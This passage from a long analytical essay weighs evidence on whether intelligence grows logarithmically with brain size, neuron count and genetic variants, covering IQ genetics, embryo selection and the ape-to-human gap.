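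The slope among people may also be the wrong one to extend, because the correlation may not be entirely causal. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, could increase both brain size and IQ without one causing the other, so a correlation of 0.24 doesn't mean that enlarging someone's brain by 10 percent would add 3.6 points. Comparing siblings removes many such influences, because siblings share a home and parents. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues did this with 1,022 participants in a brain-scanning project and found a correlation of 0.18 within families, after correcting for measurement error. This makes a causal effect more likely, but suggests that it is smaller than the correlation of 0.24 implies, which makes the chimpanzee puzzle harder to explain.

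Men's brains are roughly 10 percent larger than women's on average, so the slope predicts a male advantage of about 3.6 points, which researchers don't consistently find. A difference in brain volume between two groups can evidently have different causes and effects from a difference within one group, and this is even more likely when the groups are two species.

The true slope could also be steeper if neuron number is what matters and volume is a poor guide to it. If volume correlates at only 0.5 with neuron number and is related to IQ only through it, the correlation between neuron number and IQ would be 0.48, or 7.2 points per standard deviation. If neuron number also had a standard deviation of 10 percent, a threefold difference would correspond to 83 points. But if it varied twice as much as volume, the figure would drop to 43. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To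 Neuron Count?* mentions no study that has compared people's neuron counts with their IQs. Such a study would be hard to do because the counting method requires dissolving the brain.

### Why people differ so much

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has pointed out that some people make major discoveries while others struggle with simple problems, even though human brain sizes vary by less than a factor of two. This is puzzling if each gain in ability requires multiplying the number of neurons, because people should then differ very little.

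If brain size alone produced the usual spread of IQ scores, a 10 percent larger brain would have to add 15 points. A brain three times as large would then add 173 points, and the correlation between brain volume and IQ would be 1 instead of 0.24.

Millidge suggests that the underlying differences between people may be small but have large effects. An AI model's error falls slowly and steadily as the model grows, but a small improvement might make many new tasks possible at once. People might also exaggerate their differences, because test makers choose problems that some people can solve and others can't. They leave out the many things that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a chair, and those that nobody can.

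He also thinks that harmful mutations may explain much of the variation. Everyone carries many of them, and they might make signals in the brain noisier without changing its size. Noise would most damage long chains of reasoning, where one error spoils the result. On this view, the number of neurons sets a ceiling, and mutations determine how far below it each person falls. Removing the mutations would raise IQ only up to that ceiling, so gains would shrink and eventually stop unless brains also grew.

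Differences in wiring could also explain why some people are more intelligent than others. Millidge doubts this, partly because he expects such differences to be visible in brain scans and knows of no results that show them. But Scientific American describes a 2009 scanning study in which people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs. Early scanning studies were small, so this is only modest support. Whether the cause is noise or wiring, the weak correlation between intelligence and brain volume suggests that most differences between people come from something other than size, in which case they would be little evidence of how much adding neurons increases intelligence.

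### What more neurons do and what they cost

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a bigger brain helps even with a one-minute puzzle because more neurons mean less interference between concepts. On this account, brains need to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. With too few neurons, the concepts overlap and interfere, and learning to solve one kind of problem can make a brain worse at another. More neurons could also store more examples, but the post rejects storage as the main explanation because someone who has practised on thousands of puzzles may still lose to a talented beginner.

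A friend of Alexander's compares neurons to short straight lines used to draw a curve. More lines allow a closer fit, and more neurons allow a brain to represent more complicated patterns. For a smooth curve, doubling the number of lines cuts the largest error to about a quarter, so going from 10 lines to 20 removes far more error than going from 100 to 110. Returns diminish in this example, but they follow a power law rather than a logarithm.

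Larger brains also need more energy. The human brain is 2 percent of the body's weight and uses 20 percent of its energy at rest, or about 65 percent in newborns. AI Impacts cites evidence that a mammal's neurons in a given part of the brain use about the same amount of energy whatever their size. Doubling the neurons would then roughly double the energy they use. This limits how large a brain an animal can sustain, but it doesn't by itself make each additional neuron add less intelligence.

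Wiring is more likely to bend that curve. Connecting every neuron directly to every other would take 4,950 links for 100 neurons and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the neurons would roughly quadruple the links. Brains avoid this by grouping neurons into specialised areas with few long connections between them. As brains grow, each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others, and wiring takes up a larger share of the volume.

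Signals also have further to travel in larger brains. Doubling a signal's speed takes an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, about four times as wide, which uses about four times as much energy. Axons are thicker in larger brains, but not enough to prevent longer delays. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Smaller neurons would reduce these problems, and primates and birds have benefited from having them. But axons generate signals with tiny protein valves called ion channels, which sometimes open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one random opening hardly matters, but in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist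 who worked on these calculations, doubts that there is a fixed limit to what a brain can do. He expects "a law of diminishing returns", but the physical constraints don't determine whether that law is logarithmic.

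## What human genetics and human populations show about returns

Genes help determine how many neurons an animal has and how well they work, so we can also look for diminishing returns there. Phil Goetz did this in *Information theory and FOOM*, the forum post that started his exchange with Gwern Branwen. Goetz assumed, without working through the mathematics, that genetic information grows with the logarithm of time while intelligence grows exponentially with time. Intelligence would then be an exponential of an exponential of genetic information, so small late additions to the genome would bring enormous gains.

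Branwen replied in 2011 that if intelligence could jump like that, it should be doing so among people today, and some mutations would have large positive effects. As far as he had heard, genome surveys had instead found hundreds or thousands of variants, each weakly linked to a small gain. He added that human skulls had stopped growing long ago, and that even Ashkenazi Jews, whom he described as highly inbred and prone to dozens of genetic disorders, had gained only 10 or 20 IQ points. He concluded that intelligence looks logarithmic, with diminishing returns.

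Branwen's argument also requires the unstated premise that the variants people carry today are a fair sample of the changes evolution could have made.

### The search for large effects

A genetic variant is a place in the DNA where people differ, usually by a single letter. Branwen cited *Genome-wide association studies establish that human intelligence is highly heritable and polygenic* (2011), in which Gail Davies, Ian Deary and colleagues compared 3,511 unrelated adults at about 550,000 variants. They checked whether people who shared slightly more variants also had more similar test scores. From this they estimated that common variants account for 40 percent of the variation in knowledge and 51 percent in problem solving.

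This method gives a total without showing which variants matter. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, no single variant reached statistical significance. When the researchers used DNA alone to predict the scores of a separate group, they accounted for about 1 percent of the variation. Carl Shulman still thought the study was good news for choosing embryos by their DNA, because larger samples could identify many more common variants. Branwen took the 1 percent as a sign of diminishing returns and expected predictions to eventually account for a few percent of the variation.

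*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, analysed 490,700 people, 140 times as many as the 2011 study, and found 620 separate associations. The random error in a common variant's estimated effect is about 0.36 IQ points in a sample of 3,511, which is probably more than most variants change the score, and about 0.03 points in a sample of 490,700. Predictions in three independent groups improved with every increase in sample size, so the 1 percent from 2011 was mostly due to the small sample.

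The new data also have weaknesses. About 38 percent of the volunteers in the main database, UK Biobank, had never taken its reasoning test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 related variables. These estimates correlated at only 0.46 with real scores and probably partly reflected social background. Common variants together also appear to explain less of the variation than they did in 2011, at 16 to 23 percent, depending on which scores the researchers used.

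Branwen was right about common variants, each of which typically changes a person's score by less than 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 IQ points. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* reports 3,842 locations in the genome associated with a common factor behind six traits related to cognition. One version of the gene APOE has an unusually large effect, but only among older people. It lowers their scores and accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in their ability.

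Rare variants can have much larger effects, and the ones researchers have found are harmful. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) identified eight genes in which variants that cut a protein short were associated with less schooling, slower reactions or worse reasoning. Van den Berg and colleagues raised the number to 26 genes, and damage to any of them lowered scores, typically by 4 to 15 IQ points. For example, the 154 people with a damaged copy of ANKRD12 scored the equivalent of 7.5 points lower. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found that similar damage was associated with a lower general factor in 76,783 people without schizophrenia.

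These searches could easily miss rare variants that help. Van den Berg and colleagues studied variants so rare that each had at most eight copies among 438,285 people. They therefore pooled all the damaging variants in each gene, but damaging a gene seldom improves anything. A single variant that adds 10 IQ points would need about 67 carriers to pass the usual threshold for significance.

In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) looked for helpful variants where they should be concentrated, by comparing 1,409 people who had done exceptionally well on college admission tests at age 12 with 3,253 people from the general population. The researchers calculated that most of the high scorers had IQs above 170, but the group represented roughly the top 0.03 percent, which starts at an IQ of about 151 on the usual bell curve.

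Suppose that 1 person in 500 carries a variant worth 15 points. Carriers would be about 25 times as likely as other people to reach the top 0.03 percent, so roughly 70 of the 1,409 people in the high-intelligence group should have the variant, compared with 6 or 7 people in the comparison group. Spain and colleagues tested about 70,000 variants that alter proteins and found none reliably associated with high intelligence. This is good evidence against large positive effects among the variants they tested. But their chip could detect only variants that its designers knew about, so it would have missed new mutations.

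Comparing siblings can reveal the effects of new mutations, because a child's new mutation is usually absent from its brothers and sisters. Spain and colleagues cite Swedish research on 360,000 pairs of siblings and 9,000 pairs of twins. Severe intellectual disability did not run in families, which fits the finding that new mutations often cause it. Extremely high intelligence ran in families as much as intelligence in the rest of the range, so new mutations are unlikely to be a common cause of it.

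### Small effects and diminishing returns

Thousands of variants can each have a small effect without returns diminishing. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* explains that a polygenic score summarises a person's variants by adding them all up, each weighted by the estimated size of its effect. If each helpful version of a variant adds the same number of points, the total rises in a straight line with the number of helpful versions.

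Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect IQ. Everyone has two copies of each, and each copy is equally likely to be the helpful version or the unhelpful one. The average person has 10,000 helpful versions out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, they produce a standard deviation of 15 × √½, or 10.6 points. Each helpful version therefore adds 10.6 ÷ 71, or about 0.15 points. On average, people with 100 extra helpful versions score 115 and people with 200 extra score 130, so the second hundred adds as much as the first.

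If 20,000 places affected IQ instead, each helpful variant would add only 0.11 points, but the line would be just as straight. The small effects show that many variants contribute. Diminishing returns would mean the same variant adds less in people who already have many helpful ones.

In the example, nearly everyone has between 9,800 and 10,200 helpful versions. Someone with 10,200 would score 130 on a straight line and 129.7 on a logarithmic curve with the same slope at the average. No study of living people could detect that difference, so human genetic data can't distinguish a logarithm from a straight line, although they could reveal a much sharper bend.

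Chen and colleagues found that rare and common variants contributed additively, with no such bend. A damaging rare variant lowers scores about as much in people with favourable common variants as in people with unfavourable ones. This result depends on how the test spaces its scores, since a different spacing could make the same effects shrink or grow.

There are better signs of diminishing returns within a single gene. In the data from Chen and colleagues, people with one damaged copy of KDM5B scored the equivalent of about 8 IQ points lower on reasoning. Damage to both copies can cause intellectual disability, which usually means an IQ below about 70. If people with two working copies average 100, the second copy adds about 8 points and the first adds at least 22. But these are returns to one ingredient with all the others held fixed, and two steps are too few to show whether the curve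 is logarithmic.

### Variants that selection removes

Genome studies find a mutation's effect by comparing people who have it with people who don't, so they can't detect the effect of a helpful mutation that has already spread to everyone. Spreading that far takes roughly (2 ÷ s) × ln(2N) generations, where N is the population size and s is the reproductive advantage from each copy. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with an advantage of 1 percent takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, it takes ten times as long.

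Selection also keeps very harmful variants rare. If new mutations damage a fraction μ of the copies of a gene in each generation, and each damaged copy reduces reproduction by a fraction s, the share of damaged copies settles near μ ÷ s. If μ is 1 in 100,000, the share settles near 1 copy in 10,000 for damage that reduces reproduction by 10 percent, and near 1 copy in 100 for damage that reduces it by 0.1 percent.

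We should therefore expect common variants to have small effects, and rare variants with large effects to be mostly harmful. Researchers would find this pattern whether returns to genetic change were logarithmic, linear or prone to jumps. If a few mutations greatly increased intelligence in our ancestors, everyone now has them, so comparing people cannot reveal them. This seems the most serious weakness in Branwen's argument. The lack of large positive variants suggests that there are few easy improvements left that a single mutation could make, but it is weak evidence about how earlier improvements arose.

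### The Algernon principle

Branwen's essay *The Algernon Argument* gives a more general reason to expect few easy gains. It builds on a principle that Yudkowsky (1996) named *Algernon's Law*, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple mutation could make people much more intelligent without an offsetting disadvantage, it should already have spread.

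Branwen also cites a report about a family in which a mutation in the gene RIMS1 caused a degenerative eye disease and apparently improved cognition. If the report is right, a single mutation can increase ability, but natural selection would act against this one because of the eye disease. One family is weak evidence, though, because its members might be intelligent for other reasons.

Yudkowsky treated the principle as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Engineers could combine several changes that are harmful separately but helpful together, which evolution would rarely do. People may also value abilities that don't help them have children.

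Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, use the principle to ask of any proposed enhancement why we have not already evolved to be that way. One good answer is that conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people now have more than enough food to fuel one. Abstract reasoning is also more useful in modern societies than it was for hunter-gatherers.

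The principle requires only that an enhancement's disadvantages outweigh its advantages. This can happen without diminishing returns, when each additional unit of brain adds as much intelligence as the last.

### Why skulls stopped growing

The same distinction applies to Branwen's point about skulls. Selection stops enlarging the brain when the harm from the next increase outweighs the benefit. The invented example below gives both in arbitrary units of reproductive success.

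| Increase in brain volume | Falling benefit: benefit, cost | Rising cost: benefit, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 1,300 ml | 10, 7 | 10, 6 |
| 1,300 to 1,400 ml | 8, 7 | 10, 9 |
| 1,400 to 1,500 ml | 6, 7 | 10, 12 |

Growth stops at 1,400 ml in both cases, but returns diminish only in the first. Skull measurements alone can't tell the two apart.

There are good reasons to think the disadvantages of a larger brain increased. Bostrom and colleagues point to the energy that a growing brain takes from the mother, and to the birth canal, which upright walking keeps narrow. A baby could be born with a smaller head and grow more afterwards, but a longer childhood was much riskier for our ancestors than it is today.

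Growth in skull capacity has also paused before. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 studies of fossil skulls. Capacity changed little from about 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, and then changed little for 800,000 years. It grew again from about 700,000 to about 10,000 years ago. A pause of 10,000 years is therefore poor evidence that brains have reached a limit.

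Skulls may have shrunk since then. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decline at about 10 percent, or 100 to 150 ml, over the last 10,000 years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 ml for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and dates the reduction to after people began to think in symbols. People also became smaller, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes the decline as greater than smaller bodies would explain.

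Researchers disagree about when human brains shrank, and whether they shrank at all. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago. In 2022 Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no decline. A model of brain evolution in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a decrease of only about 20 grams, starting about 180,000 years ago.

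Diminishing returns to brain size could stop brains from growing, but they alone would not easily explain a real decline. For selection to shrink brains, brain tissue must have become either more of a burden or less useful. If the slope between brain size and IQ among living people applied, a 10 percent loss of brain size would have lowered IQ by 3.6 points, during a period in which people invented writing and science.

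### Differences between populations

Branwen's figure of 10 to 20 IQ points for Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived mainly in central and eastern Europe, is disputed, as is the idea that any difference has a genetic cause. In the best-known genetic hypothesis, Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending proposed in 2006 that work in finance and trade had favoured intelligence among medieval Ashkenazi Jews, and that inherited disorders such as Tay–Sachs disease were a side effect.

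Critics object that the estimates come largely from small or unrepresentative samples. The disorders could have become common by chance, because the population descends from few founders. Nobody has established that carriers are more intelligent. Traditions of literacy, education and city life could also raise test scores without any genetic difference.

High heritability within a population doesn't settle whether differences between groups are genetic, because those differences can have other causes. Polygenic scores don't settle it either. Van den Berg and colleagues studied only people of European ancestry, and Chen and colleagues had too few people of South Asian or African ancestry to test whether their results held in those groups.

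Even within one ancestry group, a variant can be associated with test scores for reasons other than its effect on the brain. Parents' genes influence the home they provide. People also tend to marry others of similar intelligence, with a correlation between spouses of about 0.40, compared with about 0.10 for personality (Plomin and Deary, 2014, *Genetics and intelligence differences*). Helpful variants therefore tend to occur together in the same families, which can make the effect of each one look larger than it is.

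Even if selection did raise a population's average by 15 points over 40 generations, we couldn't learn anything about returns from that gain without knowing how strong the selection was. Weak selection with constant returns would be enough to produce it. If half of the parents' advantage passes to their children, the parents in each generation need to average only 0.75 points above their contemporaries, because 0.75 × ½ × 40 = 15.

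### Embryo selection and gene editing

Whether the straight line continues beyond the range of living people matters most for proposals to increase intelligence by choosing or editing embryos. Choosing the best of several embryos has diminishing returns even if adding favorable variants doesn't. The table shows the expected gain in IQ points when parents choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score, assuming the score predicts as well within families as between them.

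| Number of embryos | Score explains 1 percent of variance | Score explains 10 percent of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 10.9 |

With the better score, going from 10 embryos to 100 adds 3.2 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 2.5. Each helpful version adds the same amount, but chance rarely puts many of them in one embryo, so the total gain grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of embryos. Branwen was right in 2011 that selection with a 1 percent score would bring little, but not because of returns to intelligence.

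Editing would not depend on chance in this way. In an online debate in 2025, a supporter claimed that the human gene pool contains "well over a thousand IQ points worth of variants". Such numbers come from adding up the effects of many variants. In the invented genome, the average person lacks 10,000 helpful versions worth 0.15 points each, or 1,500 points in all. But these effects are measured near the average, and nobody knows whether the sum would hold so far from it. Even 1,000 edits would put someone 14 standard deviations above the average number of helpful versions.

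Logarithmic returns would only slightly reduce the predicted gain from 1,000 edits, from 150 points on a straight line to 143. Errors in choosing the edits would reduce it much more. Genome studies often identify a variant that lies near the one causing the effect, and if half the edits changed the wrong variant, the gain would fall by half.

A sceptic, drawing on *Innate* by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, expected interactions between genetic variants to cause trouble. Evolution has presumably already made the easy improvements, so many remaining variants may have hidden drawbacks or help only in combination with certain others. Changing hundreds at once could disrupt brain development. Supporters replied that children of parents with very different IQs usually score somewhere in between, as expected if the effects add up. This is good evidence that effects add up in combinations that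 already occur in families, but not in those that gene editing would create.

The two sides also disagreed about whether evolution had finished raising human intelligence. One supporter cited ancient DNA as showing that polygenic scores in Europe had risen by the equivalent of 30 IQ points over 9,000 years. Another participant recalled a rise of about 15 points around the time farming spread and less than 3 since the first century. If selection was still raising intelligence so recently, many helpful variants may not have had time to spread. But these numbers come from applying genetic effects measured in modern people to populations that lived very differently, and nobody can test whether the predictions were right.

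Moderate extrapolation still seems reasonable. In the invented genome, 200 well-chosen edits to an average embryo would add 30 points. The resulting person would fall within the existing human range, which is where the evidence for additive effects comes from. Predictions of gains of hundreds of points assume that the effects keep adding up in genomes unlike any that have ever existed.

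## The gap between apes and humans as evidence for a jump

Researchers can't test genomes far outside the human range, but the human lineage has already moved far outside the range of its ancestors. Humans and chimpanzees descend from an ape that lived roughly six or seven million years ago. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while humans have been to the Moon. People who expect jumps in intelligence often point to this contrast. Whether it shows a jump depends on what the input was and how much it changed. It also depends on how much of the gap is between individual minds rather than in what people achieve together, since nobody could build a rocket alone.

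### Goetz's argument from genetic information

In *Information theory and FOOM*, Phil Goetz took the input to be genetic information and estimated it from protein domains, the modules that cells combine to make proteins. About 64 percent of these domains had evolved by two billion years ago, when all life was still single-celled. New domains have appeared much more slowly since then, even though all animal intelligence evolved in that time. He estimated that 51 percent of the information in human DNA would make at best a bacterium and 95 to 99 percent would make a chimpanzee, so the last few percent would account for all the differences between a chimpanzee and a person.

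Goetz also thought that evolution moves in spurts. The first complex cells made many new kinds of organism possible, and evolution later sped up for tens of millions of years. He expected the first AI to have a similar effect. But his argument applies to AI only if drawing knowledge from data is like building intelligence from genes, a step he marked as weak.

It is also doubtful that the input grew at all between apes and humans. Human DNA is about as long as chimpanzee DNA. Roughly 1 percent of the letters differ when researchers line the two up, but these are replacements that add no length. A commenter on the post similarly pointed out that cutting up a working computer program and shuffling the pieces keeps the number of bits the same but makes the program useless. The commenter suspected that much of what matters is which proteins cells make and when. Goetz had set this aside because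 he thought little DNA was involved in controlling it. Later comparisons of mammals suggest otherwise, because selection has preserved more DNA outside the protein-coding regions than inside them.

Goetz was right that small genetic changes can have large effects on the brain. Humans have a gene called ARHGAP11B that chimpanzees lack. It arose as a partial copy of an older gene after the two lineages separated. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues added it to marmoset fetuses, and the cortex of these small monkeys grew larger and more folded. This shows that one new gene can enlarge a primate's cortex, but it doesn't show that the gene makes the animal more intelligent.

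*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) explains how such changes can work. The number of neurons in the cortex depends on how many progenitor cells a fetus has and how long those cells produce neurons, and they do so for longer in human fetuses than in those of other primates. While progenitor cells are still multiplying, each extra round of division doubles their number, so two extra rounds could produce four times as many neurons.

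This means Goetz's steep curve and Gwern Branwen's flat one could both be right. If each doubling of neurons adds the same amount of intelligence, and a few mutations are enough to add a round of cell division, intelligence would grow with the logarithm of the number of neurons but linearly with the number of rounds.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky looks at evolutionary time and brain size instead. By his dates, *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million years to evolve into modern humans. He argues that if returns to evolution had been diminishing sharply, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

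One objection is that nobody knows whether the two stretches brought equal improvements. Yudkowsky answers that the fossil record of brain size, throat shape, tools and campfires looks like steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

The argument is stronger if we count from the first animals with brains, a little over 500 million years ago. If intelligence grew with the logarithm of evolutionary time, the last 5 million years would have added only about a seventieth as much as the 250 million years before them, when the elapsed time doubled. In those 250 million years, the reptile-like ancestors of mammals evolved into apes, and in the last 5 million years, apes evolved into humans. It is hard to believe that the second change was only a seventieth as large as the first, although nobody can measure either without a unit of intelligence.

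Yudkowsky also points out that humans have no close rivals. Many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the others, as he would expect if returns diminish and slower lineages have time to catch up. If intelligence worked the same way, he argues, chimpanzees should have had at least a simple language by the time humans had complex grammar. But Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, were close rivals until they disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Part of the gap between humans and other living apes exists because the species in between died out.

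He points out that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Evolution didn't need a hundredfold increase to get from *Australopithecus* to us, which he takes as evidence against models in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. But a fourfold increase is two doublings, and intelligence can grow a lot in two doublings on a logarithmic curve if each one adds enough. The growth in brain size rules out only a logarithmic curve that rises slowly, such as the one that made chimpanzees' IQs implausibly high.

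Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference came from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Organ size can evolve quickly, so he argues that humans would have appeared much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough.

Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If additional thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Similarly, people who already have enough light spend less on electricity when they buy more efficient bulbs. But our ancestors' brains grew, so he concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

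A simple model shows what this argument implies for the logarithmic claim. Let N be the number of neurons and k the amount of work each one does. If returns are logarithmic, the benefit to the animal is a × ln(kN), where a is the value of intelligence. The cost is c × N. The difference between benefit and cost is greatest when

N = a ÷ c

With logarithmic returns, the best brain size does not depend on the efficiency k, so a better algorithm makes the animal more intelligent without changing that size. A better algorithm increases the best size if returns follow a power law, and decreases it if they are already levelling off.

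A fourfold increase in brain size is evidence against logarithmic returns only if algorithms were all that changed. Even with logarithmic returns, the best brain size quadruples if intelligence becomes four times as valuable or the burden of maintaining each neuron falls to a quarter. Tools and language probably made thinking more valuable to our ancestors, and meat and cooking made energy easier to get. We can't determine from brain growth alone how much each of these contributed.

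### General intelligence as a threshold

On another view, general intelligence is either present or absent. A chimpanzee has many specialised skills but lacks a general method for working out new problems, and a brain that has this method can apply it to anything. The small improvement that first gave a brain this method would then produce a jump in ability.

Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a theorem that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. It was probably inspired by a result from computer science, that even a very simple computer can run any program given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve explosively, but he rejects this view of the mind. He argues that someone who can't understand linear algebra could in principle simulate a great mathematician with pencil and paper, given unlimited time, and still not understand linear algebra.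 An immortal mouse could in principle do the same. He says instead that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees.

The number thirty-seven is one of his examples of a concept that chimpanzees can't represent. The example is weaker evidence of a difference between brains than it seems. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, exact number concepts depend on cultural tools such as number words, and not all human societies have them.

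Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested a test for a threshold in the discussion below her essay *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). If a trait is useless below some level, animals should have either a lot of it or none, as with flight, but animals seem to span a range of intelligence. Primate rankings support her, since monkeys do worse than apes but still solve many of the same problems. This is good evidence that intelligence is useful at many levels, but particular abilities, such as grammar, could still have appeared suddenly.

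### An enlarged primate brain

A common reply to all these arguments is that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, as the neuron counts suggest. But Discover's *The long journey to complex thought* denies that the number of neurons alone explains human thought, and notes that some regions, above all the cortex, grew more than others. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that even the prefrontal cortex, once thought to be distinctively human, seems to have grown mostly in proportion, continuing a trend that began in an ancestor we share with other apes.

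Yudkowsky accepts that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and explains why this doesn't rule out important changes in how they work. A complex new organ needs many parts that depend on one another. If part B is useful only to animals that already have part A, then A must become common before selection can favour B. Only a few hundred thousand generations have passed since our ancestors separated from chimpanzees, which is too few for a long series of such steps but enough for many small adjustments.

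The ordinary design of the human brain is good evidence against a new organ for reasoning, but extra brain tissue could still greatly increase intelligence. If an ape's brain becomes capable of science just by growing fourfold, the extra tissue must add a lot of ability, unless something outside the brain explains much of what people achieve.

### Language and accumulated culture

Culture is the obvious candidate to explain the gap between what apes and humans have achieved. People had brains of about the modern size tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote. Human achievements have grown enormously since then without a comparable increase in brain size. An achievement such as a Moon landing therefore can't be used to measure the intelligence of an individual brain.

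In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the biological anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, particularly emphasize writing. They think other animals lack complex language but have some degree of every other ability behind human achievements, such as invention and complex inference.

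The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* shows how little individual intelligence might have to change under the hypothesis. It supposes that humans have an innate ability to use complex language and are otherwise only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. Knowledge would still accumulate over generations, and people would eventually reach space. The post also suggests that orangutans with language might in time outcompete humans without it.

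In 2007 Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested one version of the cultural explanation in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children the battery of physical and social problems whose results they later searched for a general factor. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical problems. The children got 74 percent of the social problems right and the apes 33 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. In one task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children followed the example, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube.

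Herrmann goes too far in concluding that the results contradict the "general intelligence hypothesis", on which people outperform apes because their brains are three times as large (reported in Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*). The equal physical scores were at least partly built into the experiment, because the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills were about the same as chimpanzees', according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). Older children would pull ahead on physical problems too. The primatologist Frans de Waal also objected that only the children had testers of their own species.

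The experiment shows that children's social skills develop early compared with their physical ones. This would help them absorb a culture, but the experiment doesn't show that apes and adult humans have similar general ability.

Supporters of a jump can also reply that a brain has to be able to use culture. Yudkowsky imagines transferring skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, and doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra even after a million years. In the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, a commenter asks whether a monkey with perfect communication but no other improvement could learn calculus. If it couldn't, language and individual intelligence both contributed to the difference in achievement, which can't be divided neatly between the two.

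The abilities to learn from others and to learn alone may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues describe a version of the cultural hypothesis in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* in which selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone. Species with more opportunities for social learning would then become more intelligent as individuals.

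The cleanest test would be to study a healthy person who grew up without language or culture, but no one could ethically arrange that. The known cases don't settle the matter. A girl known as Genie spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. Some researchers estimated that at 14 she had a mental age between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse, which could have harmed her development even if she had learned to speak.

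If culture was the main cause, the gain may not be repeatable, because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors probably crossed such a threshold but doubts that we are far beyond it, because people pass on skills slowly and imperfectly. He also asks why printing, which came long after speech and writing, seems to have brought larger gains than either. This is a reasonable argument that better communication can still bring large benefits, but those benefits would be to a whole society and wouldn't show how much a larger brain can do.

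### Selection for intelligence

Another reply is that evolution had never before selected for the ability to make technology. Chimpanzees' brains suit them for finding food, climbing and living in groups. Once making tools and talking became useful, selection could improve abilities that had mattered little.

Suppose each unit of selection adds one point of intelligence. A lineage that receives one unit per million years gains five points in five million years, while one that receives 100 units per million years gains 500. A graph of intelligence against time would bend sharply upwards when selection increased, even though the returns to selection stayed constant.

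Yudkowsky agrees that selection on brains probably intensified, since competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does. He allows that the apparent acceleration may reflect constant returns and stronger selection. But he thinks strongly diminishing returns are unlikely, because smaller improvements are less likely to spread. A new mutation with a reproductive advantage of 1 percent has about a 2 percent chance of spreading through the population, while one with an advantage of 0.1 percent has only a 0.2 percent chance. If each improvement to the brain had brought almost no advantage, human evolution would have become extremely slow.

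This argument sets a minimum for the reproductive advantage of each mutation, which may differ from the intelligence it adds. For example, if everyone prefers the cleverest mates, a slight gain in intelligence could bring many more children. The argument also doesn't exclude logarithmic returns to brain size. On a logarithmic curve, each extra neuron adds less intelligence as the brain grows, but a mutation that enlarges the brain by 5 percent adds the same amount whether the brain is small or large.

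### Greater information capacity

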